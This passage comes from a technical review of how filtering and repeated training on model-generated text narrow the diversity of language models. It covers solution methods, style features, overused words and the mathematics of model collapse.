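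The speed of the decline also depends on other training settings. RAFT++ limits how much one step can change a token's probability. When the researchers raised the upper limit from 20% to 28% and kept the same filter, the LLaMA model's entropy became more stable and its later performance improved.

Entropy is an indirect measure of diversity, because it falls when a model abandons a method but also when the model makes fewer random errors or words its responses more consistently. Using rejected responses in training doesn't prevent narrowing, since Wu et al. and Qin et al. both found that diversity fell under preference training.

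### Comparisons with more or fewer filters

None of the experiments above tested stacking directly, which would require varying only the number of filters over several rounds. Zeng and colleagues came closest by comparing a check of the final answer with that check plus a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. With both filters, distinct equations no longer declined over the nine rounds.

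This might suggest that a second filter can protect diversity, but the combination was not a stack. The score for each response was

r = c + s,

where c is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and s is the lowest score of any step, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The researchers kept every response with r above 0. A correct solution with a very poor step score of −0.9 still has r = 0.1 and stays. A wrong solution with a step score of 0.3 also stays. According to this formula, the process reward model removes almost no correct solutions and adds some wrong ones, so the combined rule is more lenient than the answer check alone. A stack would have kept only correct solutions whose step score also passed a threshold.

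Zeng and colleagues suggest that checking only the answer leads to similar lines of reasoning, while scoring the steps preserves diversity by favouring high-quality steps. At this threshold, though, the benefit may instead come from the extra solutions, which have wrong answers but could contain useful steps and less common methods.

The researchers also compared the two rules under three training schedules. ReST-EM retrains from the starting model each round, iterative fine-tuning continues from the latest model, and online fine-tuning also carries over the state of the optimiser. The table shows how often 32 samples contained at least one correct solution and how often they contained at least four different correct ones.

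| Schedule and filter | GSM8K, at least one | GSM8K, at least four | MATH, at least one | MATH, at least four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReST-EM, answer | 89.9% | 69.8% | 60.0% | 33.6% |
| ReST-EM, answer plus steps | 90.7% | 72.2% | 62.8% | 37.4% |
| Iterative, answer | 88.9% | 71.3% | 63.4% | 38.2% |
| Iterative, answer plus steps | 90.2% | 74.9% | 62.6% | 39.0% |
| Online, answer | 88.1% | 69.7% | 57.2% | 38.2% |
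| Online, answer plus steps | 91.4% | 76.5% | 62.6% | 39.2% |

The combined rule did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons, although some differences were small and the MATH test has only 500 problems. Requiring four different correct solutions measures variety better than ordinary pass@k does, but four versions of the same method could still meet that requirement.

Their full method, B-STaR, adjusts the sampling temperature and the threshold in every round. It chooses the settings that give the highest average balance score on a small set of training problems. For a problem with n kept responses, of which n′ are different and correct, the balance score is

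min(n′/n\*, 1) · n′/n.

Here n\* is the number of correct responses wanted per problem, which was six in the maths experiments. A set of four kept responses scores 0.67 if all four are correct and different. A set of ten that includes six different correct responses scores 0.60, because the other four are incorrect or duplicates.

Over the nine rounds, the chosen temperature rose from 0.5 to about 1.1, and the threshold fell from 0 to −0.1. The researchers explain that an early model needs cautious sampling to produce correct solutions, while a later one needs more randomness to produce varied ones. The adaptive method reached a pass@32 of 93.6% on GSM8K and 67.2% on MATH, higher than any schedule in the table. Using the final settings from the start gave only 18.2% accuracy on MATH, compared with 27.8% for the adaptive method.

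Costello and colleagues compared training with and without an answer filter, but only for one round. The smaller Gemma model's pass@20 on GSM8K was 76.0% before training. It fell to 71.6% after training on 2,000 unfiltered solutions, but rose to 83.0% when the model was instead trained on 2,000 correct ones. The filter therefore increased coverage, probably because training on wrong solutions makes correct ones less likely.

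Another experiment, on programming problems, compared a strict filter that kept only fully correct programs with a lenient one that kept programs passing at least one test. The lenient filter led to a higher pass@50 (8.6% versus 7.1%) but a lower pass@1 (0.70% versus 0.84%). This would be expected if strict filtering improves the typical response at the expense of rarer ones, but the difference in pass@50 is only two problems (12 versus 10).

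*Mind the Gap* stacked three verifiers but measured only the accuracy of the solutions the stack kept, without training on them. Mitchell's six-round experiment from 2026 compared several selection rules with random choice, but applied each rule separately. Neither study shows whether the losses from several filters multiply over rounds as the pass-rate formula predicts.

Researchers could test the effect of stacking directly by starting several runs from the same model and giving each run one more filter than the last. They would need to train every run on the same number of responses, because a longer stack keeps fewer and so loses more rare methods by chance. They could do this by sampling more responses for the longer stacks or randomly discarding survivors from the shorter ones. Counting the solution methods among correct responses after each round would then show how much each added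 filter reduces diversity.

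## Which features of style spread and which disappear

A fall in distinct n-grams or embedding distance doesn't show which features of a model's style have become rarer. In *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, Liu (2026) counted 17 features of English in the output of five models: GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, three Pythia models and one OPT model. The largest had 2.8 billion parameters. In each of ten rounds, a model wrote 3,000 texts of 256 tokens and then trained on all of them. Liu applied no quality filter and added no human text, so the experiment shows the effect of sampling and retraining alone.

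The table shows how the frequency of each feature changed in GPT-2 between the first generation and the last. Depth is the smallest number of nested grammatical relations a sentence must have to contain the feature. A writer can insert "however" almost anywhere (depth 0), but a passive needs an auxiliary verb and a rearranged subject and object (depth 2).

| Depth | More frequent | Less frequent | Average change |
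|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Discourse markers such as "however" (+126%), hedges such as "perhaps" (+44%), em-dashes (+29%) | Exclamation marks (−99%) | +25% |
| 1 | Regular past tense (+80%), conjunctions that open a sentence (+19%) | Colons (−65%), semicolons (−64%), quotation marks (−15%), coordination (−14%) | −10% |
| 2 | Adverbial clauses (+2%) | Question marks (−92%), parentheses (−57%), passives (−56%), irregular past tense (−52%), relative clauses (−28%) | −47% |
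| 3 | None | Subjunctives such as "if it were" (−53%) | −53% |

The resulting text resembles a cautious essay. One late sample begins "However, some argue that while some experts are taking steps" and continues as one long statement. The prompts may be partly responsible, because all 32 were openings of declarative sentences and so were unlikely to lead to questions or exclamations. Each round of training could then make these rarer.

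### Depth or rarity

Liu argues that a feature's depth matters more to its decline than its rarity, though rarity might also contribute because rare features are the most likely to be missing from a finite sample. A model has to make several correct choices in a row to produce a deep structure, so it produces too few of them, and the next model learns from text that contains even fewer. Across all five models, the rank correlation with a feature's rate of decline was 0.54 for depth and 0.23 for initial frequency. Depth still predicted decline after Liu adjusted for frequency.

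The evidence from GPT-2 alone is weak. Its correlation was 0.37 with p = 0.14, so if depth made no difference, chance would produce a correlation this strong about one time in seven. Three shorter GPT-2 runs with different random seeds had an average correlation of 0.14. The other four models had correlations of 0.50 to 0.71, each significant on its own, but three of them are Pythia models trained on the same data.

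Two features also fit the theory poorly. Exclamation marks have depth 0 but almost vanished. Liu argues that they started out too rare to multiply, yet hedges increased despite being barely more common in samples from the original GPT-2 (1.16 per 1,000 tokens, compared with 1.03 for exclamation marks). Irregular past tenses such as "went" count as depth 2 because they often occurred in embedded clauses in Liu's sample, although grammatically they work like "walked", which counts as depth 1. The overall correlation stayed significant when Liu moved them to depth 1.

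In the larger models, surface features spread much more than deep ones. In Pythia-2.8B, features of depth 0 rose by 345% on average, while those of depth 2 fell by only 3%. In Pythia-1.4B, passives halved but question marks rose by 44%. Whether self-training spreads words like "however" also depends on the sampling settings. When Liu sampled from the full distribution for five generations, without cutting off unlikely words, features of depth 0 fell by about 11% and those of depth 2 by 26.5%.

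As a control, Liu trained GPT-2 on 3,000 new human-written web texts in each round. In this control, depth had almost no correlation with decline (0.04), but with only 17 features, the difference between 0.04 and 0.37 could easily be due to chance. The control provides stronger evidence about the size of the changes. No feature changed by more than about 5% per round, whereas self-training reduced question marks by an average of 22% per round. But a 5% change per round compounds to more than a third over ten rounds, so ordinary fine-tuning could account for a change as small as the 29% rise in em-dashes.

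### Why complexity scores can rise

While questions and passives were disappearing from GPT-2's output, standard measures of complexity rose. The average depth of a sentence's grammatical tree increased by 45%, the number of embedded clauses per sentence by 33%, and the average word length by 25%. The share of distinct words in each 100-word stretch rose from 89% to 98%. Over the same period, the model's perplexity on its own text fell from 41 to 13, so the text became more predictable to the model while looking more elaborate.

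These averages measure how much structure a sentence contains, whatever its type. Liu attributes the rise to long sentences that chain statements together. The unit of counting probably contributes too, because Liu counted individual features per token but embedded clauses per sentence. For example, a 120-word passage might have ten sentences, with six subordinate clauses, two questions and two passives. Another passage of the same length might have five sentences, with five subordinate clauses and no questions or passives. The second has more clauses per sentence (1.0 compared with 0.6), even though it has fewer in total and is less varied.

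The sampling method may also have raised the vocabulary score. It included a repetition penalty, which makes words less likely once they have appeared in a text, so the training texts probably repeated fewer words. The score covers only short stretches of text, so it doesn't show whether different texts used the same words.

### Vocabulary, syntax and meaning across tasks

In *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023) found that vocabulary, measured over whole sets of texts, shrank. They trained an OPT model with 350 million parameters on human text for each of three tasks: summarising news, completing scientific abstracts and writing stories. For each task, they then trained five successors, each from the same base model and only on the previous model's output. To measure syntactic diversity, they converted each sentence's grammatical tree into a vector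 and averaged the distances between vectors. Each cell in the table gives the scores for human text, the first model and the sixth model, as percentages.

| Task | Distinct three-word sequences | Syntactic diversity | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 81.1, 68.5, 49.2 | 3.17, 1.65, 0.82 | 46.6, 47.2, 46.6 |
| Scientific abstracts | 75.0, 48.3, 29.5 | 4.52, 3.80, 4.10 | 40.4, 39.4, 37.1 |
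| Stories | 70.6, 44.2, 38.6 | 4.84, 4.23, 1.96 | 43.7, 41.4, 42.5 |

In Guo and colleagues' experiments, variety of wording fell in every task, while variety of meaning hardly changed. Between the first and sixth models, syntactic diversity roughly halved for news summaries and stories but rose slightly for abstracts. They conclude that creative tasks lose diversity fastest, which holds for syntax but not for three-word sequences, where the diversity score fell by 13% in stories and 39% in abstracts. The tasks are also hard to compare because they sampled stories with much more randomness than news summaries.

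A common feature can spread too far. Published abstracts in the training data often include a link to the code or data. After a few rounds, the models were writing several such links in a single abstract.

### Overused words and phrases

Developers train chat models on human preferences, which may favour particular words. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026), all the models tested tended to use longer words than people did, and most used more nouns formed from verbs or adjectives. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) identified 21 words, including "delves" and "intricate", that spread rapidly in biomedical abstracts after 2020 and that ChatGPT-3.5 overused. These words were far more common in the model's output than in Wikipedia, news and other text resembling its probable training data, which suggested that later training caused the overuse. An experiment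 with human raters was inconclusive, and the raters disliked abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, compared a Llama model before and after instruction and preference training. When both versions continued the same scientific abstracts, the later version used "nuanced" 51 times per million words and the base model used it 0.6 times. Raters then chose between pairs of abstracts with similar content and length. In 52.4% of 4,039 ratings, they preferred the abstract with more of the words that the later version favoured.

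This is weak evidence of a preference. The result is significant in a simple test, but the researchers' regression, which allows for differences between raters and between pairs, implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the 2.4-point departure from an even split could be chance. If the preference is real, repeated selection could magnify it. For example, if texts with many of these words and texts with few had pass rates in the ratio 52.4 to 47.6, then with exact refitting the ratio of the first group to the second would grow by 10% per round and 2.6-fold over ten rounds.

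The evidence is stronger for one sentence pattern. In *Not X, but When*, Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) studied the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y". Five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as people did in a reference collection. Even where the context didn't call for a correction, three of five reward models preferred the pattern to "Y, not X" in 68% to 77% of comparisons, excluding ties. A fourth had a weaker preference for it, and the fifth preferred "Y, not X". Two judges also preferred answers with the pattern to answers that simply stated Y, though one did so only slightly. Neither judge's preference depended on whether the context called for a correction.

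Peng and colleagues also found, in five families of open models, that the pattern became more frequent at each stage of fine-tuning and preference training they compared. Most of these models still used it less than people did, and the comparison doesn't show which training data caused the rise.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar habit spreading between training stages. In 76% of the datasets checked, a reward meant to encourage a playful "Nerdy" personality tended to favour responses that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The words then spread to responses written without that personality. OpenAI found many examples of them in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data and describes a feedback loop in which training on model-written responses reinforces the habit. It removed the reward and filtered out training data containing creature words. Such a filter can also remove legitimate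 uses, and OpenAI found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

Post-training can also eliminate a feature. *The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) found that essays by GPT-4.1 contained 10.6 em-dashes per 1,000 words, while essays by two Llama models contained none, though the base version of one did use them. Eight human essays averaged 3.2. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) found no significant difference in stylistic overuse between four base models and their instruction-tuned versions. However, the test could have missed large effects, because even a 13-fold rise in average overuse in one pair was not significant.

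### How filters would probably change these trends

No published experiment appears to have repeated Liu's counts with and without a quality filter, so the likely effects of each filter are inferred from its rules and known biases.

Most format rules would not change the mix of sentence types. However, a rule that requires a final answer rejects any response that ends by asking the user what they meant, so it would add to the loss of questions. A rule that requires numbered steps would probably favour connecting words such as "first" and "therefore".

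Discourse markers, hedges and asides in parentheses all make a response longer. A maximum length would therefore work against the spread of discourse markers and hedges but speed up the loss of parentheses. A minimum length would have the opposite effects.

Repetition filters would probably do little to stop overused words and phrases. A limit on repeated four-word sequences misses four uses of "however" in different sentences, as well as a stock phrase that appears once in every response. Near-duplicate removal would usually miss that phrase too, because one shared phrase rarely makes two long responses similar enough to count as near-duplicates.

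A judge that favours familiar text would further spread whatever sampling and retraining have already made common. Its effect on hedges would depend on their wording. The reward models that Fein and colleagues tested penalised "I'm not entirely sure", while those in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* favoured vague responses more than people did. A filter with both biases could remove admissions of uncertainty while spreading phrases such as "some argue".

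The closest experimental test is a second set of story-writing runs by Guo and colleagues. In one version, a classifier scored the grammatical acceptability of each story, and the researchers discarded the lowest-scoring 20% before every round of training. Lexical and syntactic diversity fell much more than without the filter. In another version, they mixed new human-written stories into the training data, which only slightly reduced the decline.

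Guo and colleagues explain that quality filters tend to favour common, less inventive writing. They didn't compare the filter with discarding 20% of the stories at random. The filter might have penalised stories with fragmentary dialogue, such as "Gone. All of it.", but they tracked only overall diversity, so we can't tell whether such lines became rarer.

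## Model collapse and the effect of selection on it

Model collapse is the loss of variance and rare content when developers repeatedly train models on model output. It can happen without any filtering. Filtering also causes this loss, and in simple mathematical models it usually does so much faster than repeated training alone.

### How refitting loses rare content

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) distinguishes two stages of model collapse. In early collapse, a model loses the rare content in the tails of the original distribution. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often has much less variance. The main cause is that every training set is a finite sample, which may leave out rare content by chance. A model too simple for the data, such as a single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks,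 can add to the error, as can biases in the training procedure.

For separate items, such as words or solution methods, this is the drift described earlier. If it continues indefinitely, only one item remains, and each item's chance of being the one left equals its original share.

Variance can vanish in the same way. Suppose a model's only property is the length of its responses, which follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). In each round, a developer draws n lengths, estimates their mean and variance, and uses these estimates to define the next model. The standard estimate of variance is correct on average, yet Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance shrinks to zero with probability 1, because errors multiply from round to round. A variance that rises by half in one round and falls by half in the next ends at 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of its original value, although the two changes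 average to zero.

This process is slow unless each round uses few samples. With n samples per round, the typical variance after t rounds is about e^(−t/(n−1)) times the original. With 100 samples per round, the variance takes about 69 rounds to halve, and 95% of it remains after five rounds. With 1,000 samples, halving takes about 690 rounds.

Shumailov and colleagues also tested the 125-million-parameter language model OPT on Wikipedia text. They split the text into passages of 64 tokens, had the model continue each passage for another 64 tokens, and trained the next model on the continuations. Training on real text had brought the model's perplexity down to 34. Training on generated text instead raised perplexity by 20 to 28 points. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance degraded only slightly.

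Over successive rounds, the models produced more text to which the original model assigned high probability. But they also began to produce text that it would almost never have written, such as a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Collapse in a language model can therefore involve new errors as well as a narrower range of output. The experiment also involved some selection, because the researchers generated the continuations with beam search, which looks for the most probable text instead of sampling at random.

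A further experiment tested whether repeated phrases were responsible for the collapse by penalising repetition during generation. The later models got worse, with perplexity double that of the original experiment, because the penalty pushed each model towards continuations to which it assigned lower probability, and the next model was trained on those.

### Keeping all earlier data

In these experiments, new text replaced most or all of the old. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this with accumulation, in which each round's output joins the original data and all earlier output. They trained small language models (9 to 125 million parameters) on simple children's stories generated by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In each round, the latest model generated a new dataset as large as the original, and the researchers trained a new model from scratch.

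When each round's new data replaced the old, the error on held-out stories rose from round to round for every model size and sampling temperature, whereas it stayed level or fell when the data accumulated. The accumulated datasets were also larger, so the researchers tested replacement again with enough new text to match the accumulated amount. Performance still worsened, but more slowly.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues explain the difference with a chain of linear regressions, each fitted to the previous one's predictions plus noise. If the data are replaced, every round adds the same amount of squared error. If they accumulate, round i supplies a fraction 1/i of the pool, so it adds only 1/i² as much. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Replacing the data with ever larger synthetic datasets gives the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows slowly but without limit. After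 ten rounds, the total squared error is 10 times the first round's with replacement, 1.55 times with accumulation and 2.93 times with replacement by growing datasets.

Some variety can be lost even when error is bounded. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on photographs of faces, accumulating data greatly slowed this loss but did not stop it. The generated faces still differed in major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses and accessories.

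For the bell curve, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) calculated that under accumulation the expected variance settles at a fraction sin(π/√n) / (π/√n) of the original, where n is the number of samples per round. This fraction is 84% for ten samples and 98% for 100. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) restates the result.

Accumulation can still produce a worse model than real data would. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a proof that as little as 0.1% of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. This is compatible with the result of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, because a model's error can stop falling while staying below a fixed limit.

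### Filtering a bell curve

Now suppose that a filter discards the shortest 2.5% and the longest 2.5% of responses in every round, and that the next model is a new bell curve fitted to the rest. Suppose also that the sample is so large that chance plays no part. If the filter keeps everything within a standard deviations of the mean, each round multiplies the variance by

b = 1 − 2aφ(a) / (2Φ(a) − 1),

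where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. Keeping the central 95% means that a = 1.96, which gives b = 0.76. After five rounds, only about 25% of the variance remains. Responses at least two original standard deviations from the mean were one in 22 at the start, and they are now about one in 15,000. The filter never rejected more than 5% of the responses in a round.

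A filter that keeps only the central half has b = 0.14 and removes 98% of the variance in two rounds. Chance alone removed 5% in five rounds with 100 samples.

Like a rule that always keeps the same share of responses, the filter in this example sets new limits every round. If the developer kept the first-round limits, about 51% of the variance would remain after five rounds, because the filter would reject fewer responses as the distribution narrowed.

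Accumulation slows the loss but no longer stops it. Suppose the developer adds each round's survivors to the original data, in batches as large as the original dataset, and fits the next model to the whole pool. The variance after round t is then

Vₜ = Vₜ₋₁ · (1 − (1 − b)/(t + 1)).

| Kept in each round | Earlier data | Variance left after 5 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central 95% | Replaced | 25% | Almost none |
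| Central 95% | Accumulated | 69% | 36% |
| Central half | Replaced | 0.006% | Almost none |
| Central half | Accumulated | 23% | 2% |

With accumulation, the variance eventually falls as a power law, in proportion to t^(−(1−b)). When selection keeps the central 95%, 1 − b is 0.24, so the total number of rounds must grow about 18-fold each time the variance halves.

Qiao and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the filter keeps the responses closest to a fixed target that may differ from the original mean. The mean moves to the target and the variance goes to zero, even though the original data stay in the pool. The variance falls at least as fast as a power law whose exponent depends on how strongly the filter narrows each batch. The proof assumes normally distributed data and a score with a single peak near the starting point.

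Their simulations suggest that the effect doesn't depend on the bell curve. The table shows how much of the original spread was left after 200 rounds with 300 samples per round.

| Type of data | Accumulated, no selection | Accumulated, selected | Replaced, no selection | Replaced, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, unequal spread by direction | 0.96 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Several groups of equal size | 1.02 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.00 |
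| Several groups of unequal size | 1.03 | 0.14 | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Heavy tails | 0.98 | 0.02 | 2.23 | 0.00 |

Chance can also increase the spread for a long time when extreme values are common, as the value of 2.23 shows. With selection, the spread fell in every case, and the results with 500 samples per round were similar to those with 100. In the data with groups of unequal size, the smallest group ended with 21% of the total under accumulation alone and 17% under accumulation with selection. When new data replaced the old, selection eliminated this group.

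### Choosing by reward

A reward model need not favour a single point. It may give equally high scores to responses that have little in common, and then the outcome is different. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* analyses this case. A model generates K candidates, and a person or a reward model picks one, choosing each candidate with a probability proportional to e^r, where r is its reward. The next model learns only from the picks. If it reproduces their distribution exactly, then

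pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · H(x), where H(x) = E[K·e^(r(x)) / (e^(r(x)) + Σ e^(r(xᵢ)))].

The sum runs over the other K − 1 candidates, and E is the average over random draws of them. The rule is the same as for the mix of styles, except that H replaces the ratio of a style's pass rate to the average pass rate. H is always below K, so one round can make an output at most K times as probable, which limits how far the distribution can move when K is small.

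Suppose 80% of a model's poems rhyme, and e^r is 2 for a rhymed poem and 1 for an unrhymed one. With two candidates per pick, the share of unrhymed poems falls from 20% to 14.7% in one round. With four candidates it falls to 12.7%, and it approaches 11.1% as the number of candidates grows.

When K is very large, H(x) is e^(r(x)) divided by its average, so t rounds multiply each output's probability by e^(t·r(x)), apart from a common factor. Preference training that maximises reward minus β times the distance from the original model gives the same distribution if β = 1/t. Ten rounds of selection are therefore equivalent to one preference-training run with β = 0.1, a tenth of the value that matches a single round.

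The average of e^r grows in every round by at least

((K − 1)/K) · Var(e^r) / e^(r\*),

where r\* is the highest reward any output can have. In the poetry example with two candidates, this lower bound is 0.04, and the actual increase is 0.053, from 1.80 to 1.853. The average stops growing only when the variance of the reward has vanished, which means that all remaining outputs have the same reward.

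The outputs can still differ from one another at that point. If the original model gave the highest-scoring outputs some probability, the process ends with only those outputs, in their original proportions. A reward that depends only on correctness therefore preserves the mix of correct methods, as an even-handed filter does. But if a reward model scores one correct method even slightly below another, the lower-scoring method eventually disappears.

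However, "eventually" may take many rounds. With a difference in reward of 0.01 and many candidates, the ratio between the two methods changes by 1% per round, so it shifts by 5% over five rounds and takes about 69 rounds to double. The theorem therefore identifies which outputs survive in the end, but a developer who runs five rounds also needs to know how large the differences in reward are.

An experiment with images shows how a reward can reduce variety without referring to it. In each round, an image model generated 50,000 small pictures from ten classes of everyday objects, and the researchers used a reward to select 2,500 for training. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that a picture showed a plane, the other classes disappeared, as expected. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it thought most likely. This reward didn't specify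 a class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, so their proportions became increasingly unequal. A judge that scores text only for "clarity" could similarly reduce the variety of writing styles.

### Original and fresh data

The theory also covers training on a mixture of selected output and original data. In the bell-curve example, if a fixed share g of every training set is original data, the variance settles at a fraction g / (1 − (1 − g)·b) of its original value. With 10% original data, the variance settles at 32% of its original value for the filter that keeps the central 95% and 11% for the one that keeps the central half. Accumulation has no such lower limit, because the original data make up a shrinking share of the growing pool.

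In the image experiment, a mixture of two-thirds real and one-third selected pictures kept the ten classes at roughly equal proportions. The average reward still rose for a while before levelling off, but it rose less than it would have with selection alone.

The proofs guarantee this stability only with a large share of original data. The distribution stays within a known distance of the original if selected output makes up less than 1/K of the training set, where K is the number of candidates per prompt. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, allow for raters who disagree with one another. They prove that the process settles at a single, stable distribution under the same threshold. Meta typically used 10 to 30 candidates per prompt for Llama 3, so the guarantees would require at least 90%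 to 97% original data. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a process with less original data may be stable too.

Zhao and colleagues find that when training includes no original data, the end result is unstable under small changes in the reward. If two responses score 1.00 and 0.99, the model eventually produces only the first, but a small change to the judge's prompt that reverses the scores would lead it to produce only the second. Mixing in enough original data limits how far such a change can shift the result.

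Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, measured the effect of fresh data on a small language model with 10.6 million parameters. The model wrote logical expressions such as "not ( True and False )", which a program can check. The original 10,000 expressions all evaluated to True. In each of 50 rounds, they trained a new model from scratch and sampled 10,000 expressions from it, without a filter. They measured diversity as the average number of edits needed to turn one expression into another, relative to length.

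When each round's output replaced the old data, diversity fell to zero by round 39. In other runs, each round added a mixture of model output and fresh expressions from the original source to the dataset.

| Fresh data in each addition | Loss of diversity after 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| None or 1% | About 36% |
| 10% | 22% |
| 25% | About 11% |

Fresh data slowed the loss but did not stop it. Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences are approximate. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) also reports that real data made repeated training more stable. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) notes in its review of the theory that stability also depends on the initial model's quality and on how the size of the training set changes.

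Correctness rose in these experiments while diversity fell, although nothing filtered out the errors. About 80% of the first model's expressions were true, and with full replacement all of them were true by round 6. This doesn't mean that the model had learned logic, because when Briesch and colleagues started from false expressions only, the share of false ones recovered in the same way. When they started from equal numbers of both, two of five runs kept the balance, two moved towards true expressions and one towards false ones.

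The sampling temperature of 0.8 probably contributed, because it makes likely tokens more likely. It would raise a token's probability from 80% to 85% in one round and, if each model copied the result exactly, to about 99% in five. A low temperature therefore acts somewhat like a filter for typical text. Error also rose faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0 in Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiments with replacement.

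A developer who counted only exact duplicates would have missed the early loss of diversity, because the number of different expressions stayed stable for about ten rounds while the edit distance was already falling steeply. The number then fell to around 400 by round 15 and below ten by round 21.

### Why verification can still prevent a loss of performance

Other researchers recommend selection as a remedy for collapse. *Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers need verification to keep scaling up with synthetic data, and analyses when selection prevents collapse. The proofs that selection causes collapse use different measures and kinds of filter, so the two sets of results don't necessarily conflict.

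Feng and colleagues focus on performance, while Qiao and colleagues measure variance. The mean never moves in the bell-curve example, so testing the model's most typical response would reveal no problem, even after the variance had almost vanished.

The filters also reject different things. A verifier that rejects only errors keeps them from building up over the rounds and leaves the acceptable responses in their original proportions. The filter in Qiao and colleagues' proof rejects anything far from its target, regardless of quality. Most judges probably fall between these cases, since they reject many errors along with some sound but unfamiliar responses. That would let accuracy rise while diversity falls, as happened in the rejection-sampling experiments.

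Selection can help or harm depending on the verifier's data. In an image experiment, Qiao and colleagues divided real pictures among ten parties, such as hospitals that cannot share records, and each party selected generated pictures using only its own real pictures. The selection kept one generated picture in four each round. The selection methods reduced collapse when every party had a representative set, but several did worse than random selection when the sets were skewed.

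The researchers measured diversity by recall, the share of real pictures that fall within the range of the generated ones. On the ten-class pictures with skewed sets, recall after ten rounds was 0.48 with random selection and 0.35 with a method that kept the pictures closest to the average of each party's own set. It reached 0.58 when the parties combined information about their pictures without sharing the pictures themselves. On photographs of faces, though, recall was higher when the method kept pictures close to the average (0.46) than with random selection (0.28). Qiao and colleagues suggest that faces are so similar in structure that even a skewed set represents their basic features.

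They also ran a small test on text with Llama-2 (7 billion parameters). They trained the model to summarise news over several rounds, using a filter that kept the outputs sharing the most wording with a reference set of only technology articles. On other topics, the model soon did worse than one trained on randomly selected outputs, and it stayed worse. The filter worked reasonably well for technology summaries, but it rejected useful examples because its reference set covered only that topic.

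*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes near-term improvements from long-term convergence. Qiao and colleagues cite it to support the claim that data selected by restricted criteria come to reflect the verifier's limited knowledge. A verifier may therefore improve a model for several rounds while slowly confining it to what the verifier recognises.

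### Filtering by the model's own perplexity

A verifier that adds no outside information may not even improve performance. Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training* on OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, much larger than the models in most studies of collapse. In each of three rounds, a model wrote a billion tokens of general text and then trained on them. It wrote either without a prompt or by continuing the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document.

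Without a filter, average scores on six standard tests fell slightly in every setting. With text written from scratch, the smaller model's average fell from 59.9 to 58.6 over three rounds, and the larger model's fell from 65.3 to 63.6. Training the smaller model on a billion tokens of real text from another collection raised its average to 60.6, so the training settings probably did not cause the decline. Real text did not raise the larger model's average, but it prevented most of the decline.

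The researchers then tried three filters on the smaller model for one round. The model generated three billion tokens, and each filter kept the third with the lowest, middle or highest perplexity, as measured by the model itself. The table includes the average embedding distance between texts as a measure of diversity.

| Filter | Average test score | Perplexity on the original data | Embedding distance |
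|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.9 | 11.04 | 0.242 |
| No filter | 59.5 | 11.34 | 0.234 |
| Lowest perplexity | 59.8 | 11.43 | 0.246 |
| Middle perplexity | 59.9 | 11.37 | 0.241 |
| Highest perplexity | 59.5 | 11.40 | 0.214 |

None of the filters raised the average above the original model's. Two avoided most or all of the small loss in test scores, but all three left perplexity on the original data slightly worse than no filter did. The most predictable text had the highest diversity score and the least predictable text the lowest, which is surprising because a filter for predictable text seems likely to reduce variety. Perhaps much of the high-perplexity text was garbled in similar ways, or embedding distance may not measure the kind of variety that this filter removes. The experiment covered only one round, so it does not show whether the effect would grow over more rounds.

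Over three rounds without a filter, embedding distance fell by 10% to 20% in the smaller model, depending on the length of the opening. But it did not track test scores consistently, so Nakamura and colleagues doubt that lost diversity was the main cause of the decline and think text quality is a more likely one. GPT-4o chose real text over text the smaller model wrote with no opening in 86% of comparisons in the first round and 98% in the third. The researchers conclude that when self-training succeeds, the gains probably come from outside knowledge that people build into the process, such as carefully designed prompts and checks. Unlike a check against known answers, a perplexity filter adds no such knowledge.

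### How far the theory is from real fine-tuning

The proofs describe models that reproduce their training distribution exactly or refit a simple curve to it. But a fine-tuned language model moves only part of the way towards its new data, and can usually still produce a style missing from that data. The proofs also describe what happens after unlimited rounds, while developers often stop after three to six. How fast diversity falls therefore matters more to developers than where it ends up, and that speed depends on how strict and how biased the filters are.

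Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* that variance takes so many rounds to become negligible that this is rarely a practical concern. Their argument fits the slow decline without selection, but the filtered bell curve lost three-quarters of its variance in five rounds.

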